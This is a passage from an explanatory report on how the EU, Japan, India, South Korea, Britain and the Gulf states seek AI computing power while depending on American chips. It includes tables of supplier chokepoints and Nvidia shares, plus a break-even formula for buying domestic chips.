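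In September 2025 all 27 EU member states called for a revised Chips Act with faster project approvals. A revision could help European carmakers avoid shortages without reducing Europe's dependence on Nvidia, because the chips carmakers run short of are different from the ones used for AI.

Japan is trying to make the most advanced processors. Eight large companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded Rapidus in 2022 to produce 2-nanometre chips with technology from IBM. Rapidus started a pilot line in Hokkaido in April 2025 and plans mass production in 2027. The government had committed about ¥1.7 trillion ($11 billion) by April 2025 and later planned to raise the total to ¥2.9 trillion. By comparison, TSMC's capital spending was about $41 billion in 2025 alone.

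If Rapidus succeeds, a factory that processed 10,000 wafers a month could make the dies for more than 2 million chips a year, at the earlier estimate of 19 B200-sized chips per wafer. But processor dies are not the main shortage, and Japan would still need foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough advanced packaging and customers willing to leave TSMC. It would also depend on American technology, so American export rules could still apply.

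India's first large chip factory, which the Tata group is building in Gujarat with the Taiwanese company PSMC, will use 28-nanometre and older processes. These are suitable for making chips for cars, appliances and power equipment, but not leading AI chips.

### Using a second foreign supplier

The quickest way for a government to reduce its dependence on Nvidia is to buy from another foreign company. Alice Recoque, a EuroHPC supercomputer planned for France at a total cost of about €550 million, will use AMD's GPUs. Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, also buys from Nvidia, but in May 2025 it announced a plan with AMD to invest up to $10 billion in data centres over five years.

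Deals with AMD can get buyers better prices, and can supply chips if Nvidia's have a design fault or a long waiting list. They don't protect against an American export ban, because AMD is also an American company.

Huawei is outside American control, but its customers risk American penalties and it may have few chips to spare. In May 2025, just after the US government warned about Huawei's Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would use 3,000 Huawei AI chips. The ministry withdrew the statement a day later.

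### Chokepoints that American partners hold

Some countries that depend on American chip designers supply things those designers can't do without.

| Country | What it supplies | Limits on using it as leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | All extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, from ASML | ASML makes their light sources in California |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory, from SK Hynix and Samsung | The companies need American permission to equip their factories in China |
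| Taiwan | Most advanced processors and packaging, from TSMC | Taiwan relies on American military support |
| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print advanced chips | Buyers can develop other sources, though slowly |

Akimitsu calculates that lithography for the most advanced chips has an HHI of 10,000, the highest possible. If ASML stopped supplying new machines, existing factories could keep working for a while, but expansion would soon stop. A halt in deliveries of Korean memory would affect Nvidia much sooner, because every new chip needs it.

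Governments have used exports of chips and chipmaking materials as leverage in political disputes. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and displays. South Korea paid companies to develop replacements, and its imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the chemicals, fell by more than 80% within a few years. Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023. In September 2025, Taiwan announced limits on chip exports to South Africa after South Africa downgraded Taiwan's representative office there, but suspended them within days to allow talks.

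No partner country appears to have threatened to withhold these supplies from the United States. Withholding them would hurt the partners' own companies, since Nvidia is SK Hynix's largest customer for high-bandwidth memory and one of TSMC's largest customers. The partners' leverage probably has more effect in private negotiations. Nvidia promised South Korea 260,000 GPUs during a shortage, perhaps partly because it needs Korean memory so much, although neither side has said so.

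### How much new compute would still be American

A simple way to judge each programme is by how much of its new computing power still comes from Nvidia or needs an American licence. The table applies this test to purchases whose chips are known.

| Purchase | Nvidia's share | Share designed by American companies | Needs an American licence now |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: 260,000 Nvidia GPUs and 4,000 RNGDs | 99.8% | 99.8% | No |
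| India: first 18,693 GPUs | At least 77% | Nearly all | No |
| Britain: Isambard-AI | 100% | 100% | No |
| EU: Alice Recoque | 0% | 100% | No |
| Saudi Arabia and UAE: chips authorised in November 2025 | Up to 100% | Probably 100% | Yes |

The Indian figures are for numbers of chips, while the others are for computing power. South Korea will buy more domestically designed chips, but even 20 times as many RNGDs would raise their share to only 3%. Alice Recoque depends least on Nvidia, but it depends no less on the United States than the others do. The entries in the last column could also change quickly, as Singapore and Malaysia found in November 2026.

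These programmes give countries more computing power and more control over where their data is stored, but leave them relying on American chips. They may deepen that reliance by adding to the software written for CUDA, although AI agents are making it easier to switch away from it.

### Is independence worth the cost?

The case against building a domestic alternative is mainly that it costs more and arrives late. Suppose home-designed chips cost x times as much per unit of compute as Nvidia's. A country that buys some of them gets less compute in normal years, but still receives some new chips if the United States cuts it off. If each unit of new compute is worth k times as much during a cut-off as in a normal year, the domestic chips are worth buying when the yearly chance of a cut-off exceeds

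(x − 1) / (x − 1 + k)

| Cost compared with Nvidia's chips | New compute is worth the same in a cut-off | Worth 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 33% | 5% |
| 2 times | 50% | 9% |
| 4 times | 75% | 23% |

Whether a domestic chip supply is worth its higher price depends on what the chips are for. A country that wants to train leading AI models has little reason to pay double for a small domestic supply, which would fall far short of what training requires if imports were cut off. A defence ministry that needs a few thousand chips to run AI systems in a crisis may find domestic chips worth the price even if a cut-off is unlikely. It could also store spare Nvidia chips, which would be simpler, but they would age.

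The formula assumes that domestic chips would still arrive during a cut-off. If American rules also stopped TSMC from making them, they would offer no protection. A South Korean chip made by Samsung with Korean memory could therefore offer better protection than a faster one made in Taiwan, though Samsung's factories also use American equipment.

A domestic chip industry can also benefit a country whose supply is never cut off. A government with a usable alternative can bargain with Nvidia for lower prices or earlier delivery, and the US government has less to gain from threatening to restrict its supply. Engineers who learn to design AI chips may also later found other companies. These benefits are hard to measure, and governments that subsidise chips have a reason to exaggerate them. Still, a modest programme that maintains some design skills is easier to justify than an attempt to replace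 Nvidia altogether.

### Governments that accept dependence

The Gulf states have accepted dependence most openly. They have money, land and energy but few chip engineers, so building their own industry would take many years. The UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. That November, the Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42, an Emirati AI company, to each buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. G42 had earlier removed Huawei equipment to satisfy the US government.

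Qatar followed a year later. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) says the agreement will allow exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of advanced American chips. At B200 prices, $20 billion would buy about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or 14 times the highest country cap in the 2025 plan. The Gulf states have probably gained far more computing power by accepting American conditions than they could have by resisting.

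Washington is encouraging other countries to make the same choice. It set up a *National SI Center* (International Trade Administration, 2026) as the main gateway for exports of American AI technology. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies to sell packages that include hardware, models, security and applications (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). The packages get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A government that buys one may depend on American companies for its models and software as well as its chips. A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without offering the whole package.

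Winter-Levy and Tawil warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) that the programme could approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway, which would add little to American influence. Washington is also offering allies easier trade in AI-related goods through Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains (PYMNTS, *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies*, 2026).

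Britain has accepted dependence on foreign chips but is trying to keep control of what runs on them. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the government is paying for domestic capacity to run models, security testing, national models and talent. A group of British companies is training an openly available model on Isambard-AI, and the government plans a £750 million supercomputer for 2030. If the United States stopped selling chips to Britain, Britain would still have the model but would have to run it on the chips it already had.
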